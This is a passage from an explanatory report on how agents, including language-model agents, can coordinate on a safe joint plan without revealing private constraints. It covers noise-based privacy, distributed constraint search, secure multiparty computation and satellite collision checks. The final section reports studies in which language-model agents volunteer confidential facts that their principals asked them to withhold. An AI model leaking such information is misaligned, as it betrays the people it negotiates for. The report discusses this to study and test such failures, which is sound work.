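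The 2025 test also hid which squares were hazardous and how much hazard the agent could tolerate, but it lost only 0.22% at an ε of 1, with δ at 0.1. The public bounds probably explain much of the difference. In 2024 the noise could raise a hazard value from 1 to as much as 3, whereas in 2025 it could raise it from 0.6 to at most 0.9. Tight public bounds reduce the loss from adding privacy partly because they leave less information to hide.

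Both tests involve only a single agent and an average constraint.

### Allowing rare violations

Dvorkin and colleagues accept a small, chosen probability of breaking a limit. In their main application, a power network, the limits are public and the customers' demands are private. The operator wants to publish how much some generators produce without revealing those demands.

Adding noise to the output of one generator would leave supply and demand out of balance, so the method plans in advance how the others will compensate. The solution is z̃ + Zξ, where z̃ is the average plan, ξ is the noise and Z describes how each part of the network responds. The method chooses z̃ and Z together so that supply always equals demand and the average plan stays far enough inside each limit:

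A_i z̃ ≤ b_i − f · σ_i

Here σ_i is the standard deviation of the load on limit i due to the noise. The factor f depends on the permitted probability of a violation. If that probability is 2.5%, an f of about 3 is enough for any symmetric noise with a single peak.

Setting a margin for each limit separately doesn't ensure that all the limits hold at once. Dvorkin and colleagues therefore also tried a more cautious version, which sets the margins so that the probability of breaking any limit stays below 2.5%. The table shows how often each version broke at least one limit with ε at 1, and how much it added to the cost of supply.

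| Nodes in network | Violations, ordinary noise | Violations, separate margins | Violations, joint margin | Added cost, separate | Added cost, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29.7% | 0.64% | 0.27% | 3.42% | 5.72% |
| 14 | 52.24% | 1.48% | 0.27% | 1.55% | 3.45% |
| 39 | 95.56% | 4.86% | 0.49% | 2.17% | 4.7% |
| 118 | 99.99% | 14.35% | 1.51% | 2.46% | 4.89% |

With separate margins, the largest network broke at least one limit in about one case in seven. A group of agents would have the same problem if each accepted a 2.5% risk of breaking its own limit.

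The operator can also check a noisy solution before using it and draw again if it breaks a limit. Splitting ε over four draws would cut the chance of ending up without a safe solution from 2.5% to below one in a million. The check reveals nothing about the demands because the limits are public. If the limits were private, A would learn something each time B rejected a draw. Dvorkin and colleagues' privacy proof doesn't cover private limits either, and their approach can't enforce a peak constraint.

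### Conditions for safe noise

Tightening works only if some joint action satisfies the tightened constraints. The two plants can always do so by shutting down, but suppose B must draw at least 3 units to keep a furnace warm. With a margin of 1, the published minimum could be as high as 5 while A's published limit was as low as 4. The plants would then find no solution, even though (0, 3) is safe. The public bounds prevent this only if some joint action is safe under every combination of limits that the bounds allow. Muñoz Medina and colleagues prove that if two neighbouring problems have no safe action in common, no method can be private and always safe with δ below 1. Benvenuti and colleagues also require the constraints to leave some slack, which rules out requiring the plants to draw exactly 6 units between them.

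Somebody also has to apply the noise honestly. A mediator could do it, but would need to know both limits. If each plant tightens its own limit, nobody else has to see the true value, and the plants can do the remaining calculations openly. But A can't check B's noise, because the noise and the published limit together would reveal the true limit. B could subtract more than it should to keep some capacity in reserve, and A would see only a low limit.

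Repeated releases weaken privacy. Suppose B publishes its limit every day with fresh noise and a margin of 1. The highest value A has seen will approach 8, and so will the average plus 1. To keep ε at 1 and δ at 0.05 over a week, B would have to divide both by seven for each release. Hiding a difference of one unit would then take a margin of about 22 instead of 3.6, far more than the cable's entire capacity. Hsu and colleagues use a sharper rule, under which the ε available for each release shrinks with the square root of the number of releases. With a δ of 0.05, however, this rule improves on simple division only after about 24 releases.

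If B's limit stays the same, B can avoid this by drawing the noise once and reusing the published limit. A could then ask any number of questions, including the twelve that would otherwise map B's limit, and learn only the published value. But an unlucky draw would also stay in place, so the plants could be stuck at (2, 2) until B's limit changes.

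## How can agents search for an acceptable joint action without showing their constraints?

Adding noise to a plant's limit hides the limit but leaves some capacity unused. The plants could instead keep their exact limits private and exchange proposals until both accept one. If they draw no power until then, a bad proposal causes no overload, whereas prices rise only after an overload has happened.

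*The Distributed Constraint Satisfaction Problem* (Yokoo, Durfee and colleagues, 1998) gave this kind of search its standard form. Each agent controls a variable and picks its value from a finite list. Constraints determine which combinations of values are acceptable, and the agents have solved the problem when every variable has a value and every constraint holds. For the plants, the variables are the two draws. Shutting both plants down would satisfy both limits. To rule that out, suppose they publicly agree to look for a joint action worth at least 14. Only (4, 2) is both safe and worth that much.

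In the related distributed constraint optimisation problem, each constraint assigns a cost to a combination of actions instead of allowing or forbidding it, and the agents look for the combination with the lowest total cost. The plants can avoid solving this problem by repeating their search with a higher target each time until it fails, although each extra search may reveal more about their constraints.

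### Asynchronous backtracking

Asynchronous backtracking, an algorithm by Yokoo and colleagues, ranks the agents in a fixed order. Each agent chooses a value and sends it to the lower-ranking agents with which it shares a constraint. An agent that receives values looks for a value of its own that fits them. If none fits, it sends back a "nogood", which is a combination of other agents' values that leaves it without an option. The lowest-ranking agent in that combination records the nogood and tries another value.

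All the agents work at once, so a report of a dead end can arrive after the values in it have changed. Agents therefore ignore any dead end that doesn't match the values they currently know. The search succeeds when every agent is satisfied and no messages are in transit. It fails if an agent derives a dead end that contains no values, because that means no combination of values works. Recorded dead ends exclude only combinations that fail, and the fixed ranking keeps agents from changing their values in response to each other forever. The search therefore always ends, and it finds a solution if there is one.

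Yokoo and colleagues give privacy as one reason not to collect all the constraints in one place. But in their algorithm, the lower-ranking of two agents checks the whole constraint between them, so if A ranks above B, A has to give B its transformer limit before the search begins.

### Splitting a constraint in two

Brito, Meisels and colleagues (2008) remove this requirement in *Distributed constraint satisfaction with partially known constraints*. They split each two-agent constraint into halves, each known to only one of the agents, and accept a combination of values only if both halves allow it. The plants' private limits are such halves. In the single-phase version of the algorithm, the agents send each other their values and both check them. If the higher-ranking agent objects, it keeps its value and tells the other to change.

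Suppose A ranks above B and tries its largest draw first. The algorithm doesn't look ahead, so A starts at 6 even though its own transformer leaves no room for a reply that would reach the target. Leaving out an opening choice that B would make at the same time, the search takes eight messages:

| Message | What the other plant learns about the sender's limit |
|---|---|
| A proposes 6 | Nothing |
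| B answers 1 | B accepts (6, 1) |
| A refuses | A refuses (6, 1) |
| B reports a dead end at 6 | B refuses (6, 2) and anything higher |
| A proposes 5 | Nothing |
| B reports a dead end at 5 | B refuses (5, 2) and anything higher |
| A proposes 4 | Nothing |
| B answers 2 | B accepts (4, 2) |

A doesn't object to the last answer, so B learns that A accepts (4, 2) as well.

If each plant knows how the load on the other's equipment depends on the two draws, these verdicts reveal both limits, just as a mediator's announcement would. A can work out B's limit before the plants agree, because B accepts (6, 1), which would put 8 units on the cable, and refuses (5, 2), which would put 9.

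The order of the proposals affects what each agent reveals. If A worked upwards from 0, B would report dead ends at 0, 1, 2 and 3 before accepting 4. A would learn that B refuses all six other joint actions that reach the target and suit A's transformer. B would learn only that A accepts (4, 2).

Brito and colleagues prove that the split version can generate exactly the same dead ends as the original, so it is still guaranteed to find a solution if one exists.

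### Sending options instead of choices

Backtracking also shows agents what their neighbours have chosen. To avoid this, Brito and colleagues use distributed forward checking. An agent hides its choice and sends each neighbour a list of the neighbour's values that are compatible with it. The agent also sends a serial number in place of the hidden choice, so that agents can recognise when a dead end is out of date.

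In one example, two agents have to place a queen and a knight on a four-by-four chessboard, with squares numbered from 1 to 16, so that neither piece attacks the other. Neither agent knows which piece the other holds. The queen takes square 1. With backtracking, the knight's agent tries squares 1 to 6, which the queen's agent refuses one by one, then skips 7, from which the knight would attack the queen, and succeeds with 8. With forward checking, the queen's agent sends a list of the squares the queen does not attack, which are 7, 8, 10, 12, 14 and 15. The knight's agent tries 7, meets an objection and moves to 8.

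Sending the list avoids several refusals but reveals far more. Anyone who knows chess can tell from those six squares that the other piece is a queen in that corner. In general, a refusal reveals one entry of an agent's constraint table and a list reveals a whole row, although the recipient doesn't know which of the sender's choices the row belongs to.

Forward checking would hide nothing from either plant. Once A settles on 4, its transformer and the target leave B only a draw of 2, so A's list for B contains only that number, and B's list for A then contains only 4.

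### Measuring what leaks

Brito and colleagues measure privacy by entropy, the number of bits of uncertainty that an agent has about the others:

H = −Σ_i p_i · log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the probability of the i-th possibility, and the privacy loss is how much H falls during the search. All constraints that an agent can't rule out are treated as equally likely, which is the coin-toss assumption again, so H starts at 28 bits for plant A.

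By this measure, B reveals only one bit in the eight-message search, by accepting (4, 2), because its other verdicts concern joint actions that A's transformer already rules out. Yet A could work out B's entire limit from those verdicts. The measure treats each verdict as independent of the rest, so it underestimates leaks about constraints with a simple form.

The experiments used random problems with 15 agents and ten values each. Between 10% and 90% of the combinations in each constraint were forbidden.

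| Algorithm | Search effort | Who learns the final choices | What agents reveal about constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard backtracking | Lowest | Lower-ranking neighbours | Their whole half, in advance, to lower-ranking neighbours |
| Split constraints, single phase | More than twice as high | All neighbours | One entry per refusal |
| Forward checking | Highest | Nobody directly | One row per list |

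The single-phase version always left at least as much uncertainty about constraints as standard backtracking. Forward checking protected the final choices best but protected constraints worst in all but the loosest problems. When at least half of all combinations were forbidden, half or more of the agents could completely reconstruct a constraint they shared with a neighbour. To do so, they must work out which row belongs where, which can take a lot of computation that entropy does not account for.

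Giving up privacy doesn't always make the search much faster. In *Asymmetric Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2014), agents can assign different costs to the same combination of choices. Disclosing all these private costs upfront made the search only moderately faster than revealing them as needed.

Entropy also gives every secret equal weight. *Privacy Loss in Distributed Constraint Reasoning* (Maheswaran, Pearce and colleagues, 2006) offers a general framework for comparing measures of privacy loss, based on how agents value what others can infer about their possible states. *Distributed Constraint Problems for Utilitarian Agents with Privacy Concerns, Recast as POMDPs* (Savaux, Vion and colleagues, 2017) assigns a value to each secret. In its example, a student can't meet at 10 am because of a second job. Keeping this quiet is worth $2,000 to the student, and agreeing on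 a meeting is worth $5,000.

Savaux and colleagues' agents weigh these amounts before they send a message, and may stop searching if reaching an agreement would reveal more than the agreement is worth. In tests on meeting scheduling, this reduced the privacy loss considerably without making the solutions much worse. But agents that can stop early are no longer guaranteed to find an agreement. If plant B stopped after the second dead end, the plants would miss (4, 2).

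### False options

Because forward checking exposes so much about agents' constraints, Brito and Meseguer's *Distributed Forward Checking May Lie for Privacy* lets agents send some false lists. An agent with ten real options might pretend to have eleven. Whenever it picks the invented option, it sends its neighbours a false list.

To keep the answer correct, the agent must keep all its real options available and correct each lie within a time limit, either by switching to a real option or by reporting a dead end. This limit must be shorter than the period of silence after which the group declares the search finished. The agents then can't settle on a false list, because a correction would still be due. They also can't wrongly conclude from a false list that no solution exists, because any dead end based on it includes the invented choice as a condition and lapses when the sender moves on.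 The plants would also have to wait until the search was over before switching anything on.

Brito and Meseguer counted how many constraint tables were still consistent with what an agent had seen. When agents did not lie, at least one agent could identify a neighbour's table exactly in solvable problems where half of all combinations were forbidden. When each agent lied by inventing one option, at least about 10²⁷ tables remained possible. Inventing more options made no difference, because an observer can only be certain of the last list.

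Lies helped much less in problems without a solution, where agents may have to reveal all their real rows before they can give up. With 60% of combinations forbidden, the smallest count rose from 1 to about 3 with one invented option, 20 with three and 221 with five. The search took about as much work as if the agents really had that many more options.

These counts overstate the protection because lists that might be false are counted as revealing nothing. If an agent has ten real options and one invented one, at most one of the eleven lists it sends is false, so an observer who weighs the probabilities can still learn a great deal.

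### Four kinds of privacy

*Protecting Privacy through Distributed Computation in Multi-agent Decision Making* (Léauté and Faltings, 2014) distinguishes four kinds of privacy, since agents may want to hide more than their constraints. Agent privacy conceals who takes part. If a chief executive is arranging meetings with a journalist and the head of another company, the journalist could guess at a merger from learning who else is involved. Topology privacy conceals which constraints exist, since an airline's interest in an airport suggests the routes it is planning. Constraint privacy conceals what the constraints require, such as when somebody is free. Decision privacy conceals what each agent chooses.

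None of these covers nominal leakage. *Privacy of Existence of Secrets* (Silaghi, Silaghi and Mandiau, 2019) adds that agents may want to hide whether a solution exists, or that they have any secrets.

Léauté and Faltings avoid trial and error because the running time of a search can reveal how tight the constraints are. They build on DPOP, an algorithm that arranges the agents' variables in a tree. Starting at the bottom, each agent sends a table to the one above. The table shows, for each choice further up, the smallest number of constraints that the sender and the agents below it must break. The agent at the top picks a value that breaks none, and the decisions travel back down.

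Their three main variants add more and more protection:

| Variant | Participants | Problem structure | Constraints | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-DPOP+ | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| P3/2-DPOP+ | Full | Partial | Partial | Full |
| P2-DPOP+ | Full | Partial | Full | Full |

P-DPOP+ replaces the names of variables and values with random codenames, so that agents can pass on a table without learning whose choices it concerns. The agent behind a codename also supplies large random numbers to disguise the table, and subtracts them when the table reaches it. Agents in between can compare their own options but usually can't tell whether any option breaks a constraint. But if a table concerns only the recipient's choice, the recipient can see which of its options are feasible for the agents below.

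P3/2-DPOP+ no longer sends decisions down the tree. The agents repeat the calculation with each variable at the top in turn, and the agent at the top keeps its choice to itself. They use encrypted, shuffled lists to hide the order. P2-DPOP+ also encrypts the tables so that agents can combine yes-or-no answers without reading them. All the agents must take part to decrypt the result. This encryption can't combine tables from two branches, so the agents must form a single line, which makes the tables larger.

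All three variants assume that each agent knows every constraint in which its variable appears. To keep its limit private, A must therefore create its own copy of B's draw, write the limit in terms of that copy, and agree with B that the copy equals the original. B does the same with A's draw. Each plant then learns the other's draw, so they give up decision privacy between themselves.

P-DPOP+ would also expose one plant's limit to the other. If B's draw is at the top of the tree, A's table covers only B's draw and B's copy of A's draw. B supplied the random numbers that disguise the table, so B can subtract them and see which joint actions A accepts. The plants would need P2-DPOP+ to prevent this.

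The stronger variants take a lot of computing time. Léauté and Faltings gave each algorithm ten minutes on an ordinary computer of the time. In one test, neighbouring agents had to choose different colours from a set of three. P-DPOP+ solved problems with up to 12 agents. A version that reuses codenames, and so reveals more about the structure, typically solved problems with 22 agents in under 30 seconds. P3/2-DPOP+ took between ten and a thousand times as long as P-DPOP+, and P2-DPOP+ ran out of time at ten agents. In other tests, the versions with full constraint privacy handled at most four meetings, five requests for airport slots or five players in a game. A fully cryptographic solver failed beyond six agents in the colouring test but was at least ten times as fast in the game.

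Léauté and Faltings assume that agents are honest but curious and don't collude. According to *A Privacy Preserving Collusion Secure DCOP Algorithm* (2019), all earlier private algorithms for distributed constraint optimisation relied on agents not colluding. The paper introduces an algorithm that withstands collusion and is practical for moderately sized problems.

### What a complete search guarantees

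A complete search finds a jointly safe action if the agents' lists contain one, and otherwise shows that they contain none. The action it finds satisfies every limit separately, so one agent's slack can't make up for another's overload. Complete search also suits peak constraints, as long as the agents carry out exactly the joint action they found.

The guarantee depends on agents stating their constraints truthfully. Léauté and Faltings note that if an agent claims a looser limit than its real one, the solution may violate the real limit, and that claiming a tighter limit may leave the group with no solution.

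The constraints must also stay the same during the search. Suppose B has reported a dead end at 3, and then cold weather lets B's cable carry 9 units. The joint action (3, 3) is now safe and worth 15, but A won't propose 3 again unless the plants discard their records. In a constrained Markov game, the agents would have to search again whenever the state changed their options.

Continuous constraints have to be turned into lists before the search. Meel and Ulukus also do this, representing linear limits by the discrete points that satisfy them. If the plants considered only draws of 0, 3 and 6, they would find no safe joint action worth 14, although (4, 2) exists. Learned constraints have to be listed too. If B relies on a neural network to predict when its cable will overheat, it has to evaluate the network for every listed combination, and the search will use those predictions even where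 they are wrong.

Finer lists make the search slower. *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination* (Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time of exhaustive search as proportional to bⁿ for n agents with b options each. Ten plants with seven possible draws each have about 282 million joint actions. The paper also finds that language models coordinate better when given part of an algorithm to follow, but that simple local rules help them more than complex global search procedures.

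Larger groups can use local search, in which agents repeatedly improve a complete set of choices. *GDBA Revisited* (2025) tests such a method on problems with 120 agents and ten values each, far larger than the problems the private algorithms above handle. But local search can stop at a joint action that violates an agent's constraints, and it can't prove that no safe joint action exists.

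## Can cryptography find a safe joint action and reveal nothing else?

In a search, each plant learns something about the other's constraints from every proposal and refusal it receives. Secure multiparty computation replaces these messages with numbers that look random to the recipient but still combine to give the right answer. The parties learn only the result, as if a perfect mediator had announced it.

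Biçer (2017), in *Efficiency Optimizations on Yao's Garbled Circuits and Their Practical Applications*, introduces secure computation with the example of two rich people who agree that the richer one should pay for dinner but don't want to reveal how much they own. Andrew Yao posed and solved this problem, then showed that two parties can securely compute any function that a reasonably small circuit can compute. Later work extended this to larger groups.

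### Sharing a secret

In secret sharing, an agent splits a number into random-looking pieces, called shares, and gives them to different parties. Suppose the secret is 1 and the agents calculate modulo 5, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 5. The agent picks the first share at random, say 4. The second share must then be 2, because 4 + 2 = 6, which leaves a remainder of 1. A party that sees only one share learns nothing about the secret, because that share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 4 whatever the secret is.

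Parties can add shared secrets without seeing them. Suppose a third plant, C, joins A and B, and the three want to know whether anyone objects to a proposed joint action. Each plant writes down 1 if it objects and 0 if it doesn't, and splits this number into one share for B and one for C. Here only B objects:

| | Objection | Share for B | Share for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Plant B | 1 | 4 | 2 |
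| Plant C | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Total, modulo 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Total × 3, modulo 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

B's shares add up to 2 and C's to 4. If they sent these totals to A, A could add them and learn that there was one objection. To hide the number of objections, B and C secretly agree on a random multiplier from 1 to 4, in this case 3. They multiply their totals by it and send A the results, 1 and 2. A adds these, gets 3 and announces that somebody objects.

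If nobody had objected, A would have got 0 whatever the multiplier. With one or more objections, A is equally likely to get 1, 2, 3 or 4. The 3 could come from one objection times 3 or from two objections times 4, so A can't tell how many there were.

The modulus must be prime. Modulo 4, two objections multiplied by 2 would give 0, and A would announce that an unsafe joint action was safe. The modulus must also be larger than the number of plants, because three objections would add up to 0 modulo 3.

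The plants must not collude. If A gave B its 3, B could undo the multiplication and find that its own objection was the only one. B and C could also combine their shares and read A's objection directly.

Even without collusion, the answer reveals something. Suppose A doesn't object to a joint action and thinks B and C are each equally likely to object or not. Learning that somebody objects raises A's probability that B objects from 1/2 to 2/3. With only two plants, A would know that B objects. Cryptography can't prevent this, because A needs only its own verdict and the answer to work it out. If A and B checked every joint action this way, they would reveal the whole jointly safe set, so they need to keep the individual checks secret too and reveal only the final choice.

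### Calculating with hidden results

If each agent writes 1 to accept a joint action and 0 to refuse it, the product of their verdicts is 1 only when the action is safe, so the agents need a way to multiply shared numbers.

*Solving a distributed CSP with cryptographic multi-party computations, without revealing constraints* (Silaghi, 2003) uses Adi Shamir's method for sharing a secret. In its simplest form, the secret is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and each agent receives the line's height at one other point. Any two agents can work out the line, and so the secret, by combining their points, but a single point is consistent with every possible secret. The table shows how three agents could share an acceptance and a refusal modulo 7, and what each gets by multiplying its two shares.

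| | Agent 1 (x = 1) | Agent 2 (x = 2) | Agent 3 (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance, 1 + 4x | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Refusal, 0 + 3x | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Product of the two shares | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Multiplying two lines gives a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the product of the two secrets. Three points determine a parabola, and here the crossing is at 3×1 − 3×5 + 5 = −7, which is 0 modulo 7. The product is 0 because one of the verdicts was a refusal. To keep this result secret and continue calculating, each agent splits its product into fresh shares. The agents then combine these shares with the same weights, 3, −3 and 1, which puts the result on a new line.

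This method protects against any group of colluding agents smaller than half of the total. With three agents, it protects against one curious agent, but with two it protects against none, and Silaghi calls the privacy "irrelevant" in that case.

The two plants could use Yao's method, garbled circuits, which Biçer describes as usually the better choice for two parties. A writes the calculation as a network of simple logic gates. It gives every wire two random codes, one meaning 0 and one meaning 1, and encrypts each gate so that a pair of input codes unlocks only the correct output code. B gets the codes for its own limit through oblivious transfer, a procedure that hides from A which codes B took. B then works through the network without knowing what the codes mean, and A reveals the meaning of only the final ones.

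If the calculation picks the best safe joint action, the nominal leakage of (4, 2) remains, but neither plant sees any of the steps. The protection relies on encryption that is hard to break and on both plants following the protocol.

### Encrypted constraint solvers

Researchers have also built secure versions of the constraint searches described earlier. In *Secure Distributed Constraint Satisfaction*, Yokoo, Suzuki and Hirayama (2002) give the search to outside servers that can't read the problem. Each agent fills in a table for every value it could choose, showing which of the other agents' choices would conflict with that value. Plant A would fill in seven tables, one for each possible draw. The agent writes 1 for "compatible" and another fixed number for "conflict", then encrypts every entry.

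The encryption includes fresh randomness, so two entries with the same meaning look different. It also lets anyone multiply encrypted entries without reading them, and the product decrypts to 1 only if none of the entries was a conflict.

The agents then disguise the values. Each agent in turn shuffles the columns of all the tables in a secret order, refreshes the encryption and passes the tables on. A draw of 4 might be renamed "value 2". As long as one agent keeps its shuffle secret, nobody can trace the new names back to the old ones. The servers run an ordinary backtracking search on the renamed values, and each agent learns only its own part of the solution.

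Several servers hold parts of the decryption key, and the designers can choose how many would have to collude to break the encryption. With two servers, neither can decrypt anything alone, but together they could read all the tables, including those the agents published before shuffling.

Ten plants with seven possible draws each would need only 4,900 encrypted entries. But the tables record conflicts only between pairs of agents. If all ten plants shared a transformer, whether two draws were compatible would depend on the other eight plants' draws, which a pairwise table can't record. The search can also take exponential time, as ordinary backtracking can.

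Silaghi's solver needs no servers and handles constraints that involve any number of agents. Each agent splits its verdict on every joint action into shares. For each joint action, the agents multiply their verdicts to get p, which is 1 if everyone accepts and 0 otherwise. They then go through the list in order and update two shared numbers:

found ← found + open · p

open ← open · (1 − p)

At the start, found is 0 and open is 1. The first joint action that everyone accepts changes found to 1 and open to 0, and neither value changes again. The agents hold only shares of these numbers, so they don't notice when this happens and continue to the end of the list. The running time therefore doesn't reveal where in the list the solution was. Further calculations of the same kind extract each agent's part of the solution.

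If the agents get the first solution in a known order, they learn that every earlier option was refused. Silaghi's second version avoids this by having them secretly shuffle the problem first, so that they get a random solution. The two plants would do better with a known order, from the most valuable joint action to the least, because the first solution would then be the best one. The plants could infer most of the refusals this revealed from the best joint action anyway.

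However, the agents must process every joint action. This is easy for two plants, but ten plants have 282 million joint actions. At around ten multiplications per joint action, one pass through the list would take nearly three billion multiplications. For each one, every plant would have to send a fresh share to each of the nine others.

Silaghi and Faltings, in *A Comparison of Distributed Constraint Satisfaction Techniques with respect to Privacy*, write that cryptographic methods replace a trusted party with a set of agents who can play that role only together. They warn that after a successful attack, no agent can know how much privacy it has lost. In an ordinary search, plant B at least knows which proposals it has refused. They also point out a weakness in an earlier method by Silaghi that relied on shuffling the problem. Agents who obtained the shuffled version might recognise their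 own constraints, work out part of the shuffle and so discover other agents' secrets.

### Testing the best options first

Meel and Ulukus avoid going through the whole list. One agent, the leader, tests its own best options first and stops as soon as it finds one that everyone accepts. To keep costs down, they choose the agent with the fewest acceptable options as leader if all agents have equally many computers. In the two-plant example this is B, which accepts 23 joint actions, compared with A's 28. The plants would then proceed as follows:

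1. B sorts the joint actions it accepts by value. The best is (6, 1), worth 15, followed by (4, 2), worth 14.
2. A stores its verdicts on all 49 joint actions, as ones and zeros, on two computers that don't communicate with each other.
3. B sends 49 random numbers, modulo 5, to the first computer. It sends the same numbers to the second computer, but adds 1 to the number in the position of (6, 1).
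4. Each computer adds up the numbers in the positions of the joint actions that A accepts. It then adds a random number known to both computers but not to B, and sends B the total.
5. B subtracts the first total from the second. Everything cancels except the extra 1, which is included only if A accepts (6, 1). B gets 0, so A refuses.
6. B repeats the test for (4, 2) with new random numbers, gets 1 and announces the result.

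Each computer receives a row of random numbers, so neither can tell which joint action B is asking about. The random number that the computers add hides A's other verdicts from B. If several options are worth the same, the leader adds a 1 for each and learns how many of them the other agent accepts. It asks about them individually only if the other agent accepts some but not all of them.

Each question is as long as the public list of joint actions, so the total communication depends on both the list's length and the number of questions. For the two plants, Meel and Ulukus's formulas give the following totals. The last row gives the total for using private set intersection, a protocol that finds everything two private lists have in common, and then picking the best shared option.

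| Method | Leader | Numbers exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Best options first | B | 200 |
| Best options first | A | 600 |
| Whole overlap first | B | 2,300 |

A would need more questions as leader because it has five acceptable joint actions worth more than 14, while B has one.

Meel and Ulukus give two versions for larger groups. In the star version, the leader questions every other agent directly. The others disguise their combined answer with a random non-zero multiplier that the leader doesn't know, as B and C did in the objection check. In the ring version, each agent adds its own verdicts to a disguised message and passes it on until it returns to the leader. In an example with four agents and ten films, the star version takes 264 numbers and the ring version 54. Finding the whole overlap first would take 330 and 80, respectively.

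The messages stay private no matter how much computing power an agent has, which isn't true of methods based on encryption. However, the protocol assumes that agents are honest but curious and don't collude, and that every agent except the leader has at least two computers that don't communicate. The last assumption is awkward for the two plants because A owns both computers. If A compared the messages they received from B, it would learn that B had asked about (6, 1) and therefore accepts it. A could store its verdicts with two rival cloud companies, but then each company could read them.

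Some information also leaks outside the messages. Meel and Ulukus assume that everyone knows how many options each agent accepts. If A knows how the draws load B's cable and that B accepts 23 joint actions, it can work out B's exact limit, because a limit of 7 would allow 19 and a limit of 9 would allow 26. The plants could keep these counts secret by choosing the leader some other way and preparing enough random numbers for the longest possible search.

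The number of rounds also appears to leak information. A's computers can count two rounds, and A later learns that the best safe joint action is worth 14, so A can conclude that B accepts joint actions at exactly one value above 14. The ring version avoids this by testing every value on the public list, whether or not the leader has an option with that value. Everyone can then work out the number of rounds from the final result. The two plants could do the same, but they would need 16 rounds instead of two.

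Meel and Ulukus also assume that some shared option exists, so a leader left with a single untested option accepts it without asking. B's last option is (0, 0). If A also needed some power to keep a furnace warm and no safe joint action existed, B would announce (0, 0) as the solution even though A refuses it. The plants should therefore always test the last option.

### Checking for satellite collisions

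Satellite operators have a slightly different problem. They can agree publicly on what counts as too great a risk of collision but want to keep their orbits private. To calculate the probability of a collision, somebody needs to know both satellites' positions, velocities and sizes, and how uncertain the positions are.

A 2014 RAND Corporation report proposed using secure multiparty computation to calculate the probability that satellites will collide, according to *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities* (Hemenway, Lu and colleagues, 2016). The calculation involves a complicated integral that requires high precision, but secure protocols usually work with whole numbers or single bits. Hemenway and colleagues developed a protocol that takes a few minutes on an ordinary laptop. They also show how to add authentication codes that enforce honest behaviour during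 the calculation.

Cybernetica's *Estimate satellite collision probability on encrypted trajectories* describes a similar system, built with the company's Sharemind software in a US defence research programme.

*Encrypted Computation of Collision Probability for Secure Satellite Conjunction Analysis* (Suh, Hibbard and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent design that replaces the integral with random sampling. It uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Two operators send encrypted data to a cloud server, which calculates the satellites' relative position and velocity. The server then generates many random positions that fit the uncertainty in the two orbits and counts how many would be collisions. If 3 out of 10,000 samples are, it estimates the collision probability as 0.03%.

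The encryption supports addition and multiplication but not square roots, division or comparisons. For square roots and division, the server multiplies the encrypted number by a random one and sends the product to an operator. The operator decrypts the product, does the calculation and returns the encrypted result. The server then removes the effect of the random number. The server can use a similar method to check whether a sampled distance is smaller than the combined radius of the satellites.

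The error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, getting a typical error of 10% of that value takes about a million samples, each with its own encrypted comparison. The protocol may therefore be much slower than the 2016 one when collisions are unlikely. Suh and colleagues leave its computing and communication costs and a detailed security analysis to future work.

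The server mustn't collude with either operator. During the calculation it holds both satellites' data, encrypted with one operator's key. If it passed the data to that operator, the operator could read the other's orbit. Suh and colleagues assume a politically neutral server but acknowledge that one may not always be available. Finding such a server is similar to finding a trusted mediator, although a server that can't read the data on its own requires less trust.

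Practical systems must also handle gaps in the data. Operators record a satellite's path as positions at separate times, and two satellites may be closest between those times. *Interpolation of Satellite Orbital States in the Context of ShareSat* (Varkel, 2026) extends a secure collision-checking system to estimate the positions and velocities in between without revealing the recorded ones. In tests with European Space Agency data, only the version that used six recorded points for each estimate was precise enough for both position and velocity.

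Operators can learn from a collision probability whether their current plans are safe, but not which satellite should move. They could repeat the check with different manoeuvres until they found a safe pair, but each result would reveal a little more about the other satellite's orbit.

### True inputs and actual behaviour

A secure protocol calculates with whatever numbers the parties enter. Authentication codes can detect tampering with the calculation, but they can't detect that an operator entered the wrong orbit from the start. If plant B entered a limit of 9 instead of 8, the protocol would correctly compute (3, 3) as the best joint action, and the plants would overload B's cable by 1 unit.

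Computing a safe joint action also does not ensure that the agents carry it out. After agreeing on (4, 2), A could still draw 6, which would put 8 units on the transformer and 10 on the cable.

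## Do language-model agents keep their constraints private and still agree on a safe plan?

Agents built on language models usually negotiate in ordinary prose, which, unlike a secure protocol, doesn't restrict what they can send each other. The manager of plant B might tell such an agent that the old cable carries 8 units, that B's own draw counts double, and that A mustn't find out either fact. The agent could then turn down (3, 3) by writing "That won't work for us" or "That would put 9 units on a cable rated for 8". Both replies prevent the overload, but the second reveals the limit, and only the model's judgement determines which one it sends.

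B's agent needs the limit to negotiate, so B can't solve this by hiding it from the agent. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes the same problem for purchasing agents and concludes that organisations must check outgoing messages as well as control access to data. The common technical standards don't include such checks. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), the A2A standard for communication between agents specifies how messages travel but doesn't address whether the negotiation is fair or resistant to manipulation.

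Agents can leak information that nobody asked for. In examples from *Loyal Agents* (2026), an agent makes a legitimate request and adds a supporting fact that the other side didn't need. In one case, the same model leaked nothing in another run of the same scenario.

An agent can keep a limit secret yet agree to a plan that breaks it, or reveal a limit and still stay within it, so leakage and safety need separate tests.

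### Private calendars

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, May 2026) gives language models a problem much like the two plants'. Five agents each manage a private calendar with 16 slots. Five meetings arrive one after another, and the three agents involved in each must enter it in the same slot. Some existing commitments can't move, and moving any of the others adds a penalty of 1 to 3 points. The agents discuss each meeting, then update their calendars separately. For comparison, a solver that sees every calendar finds the schedule with the lowest total penalty.

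Seven models took part, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini. They booked 77% to 93% of their meetings and averaged 0.18 to 1.49 points per game worse than the optimum. Only 358 of 630 agents booked every meeting they were assigned.

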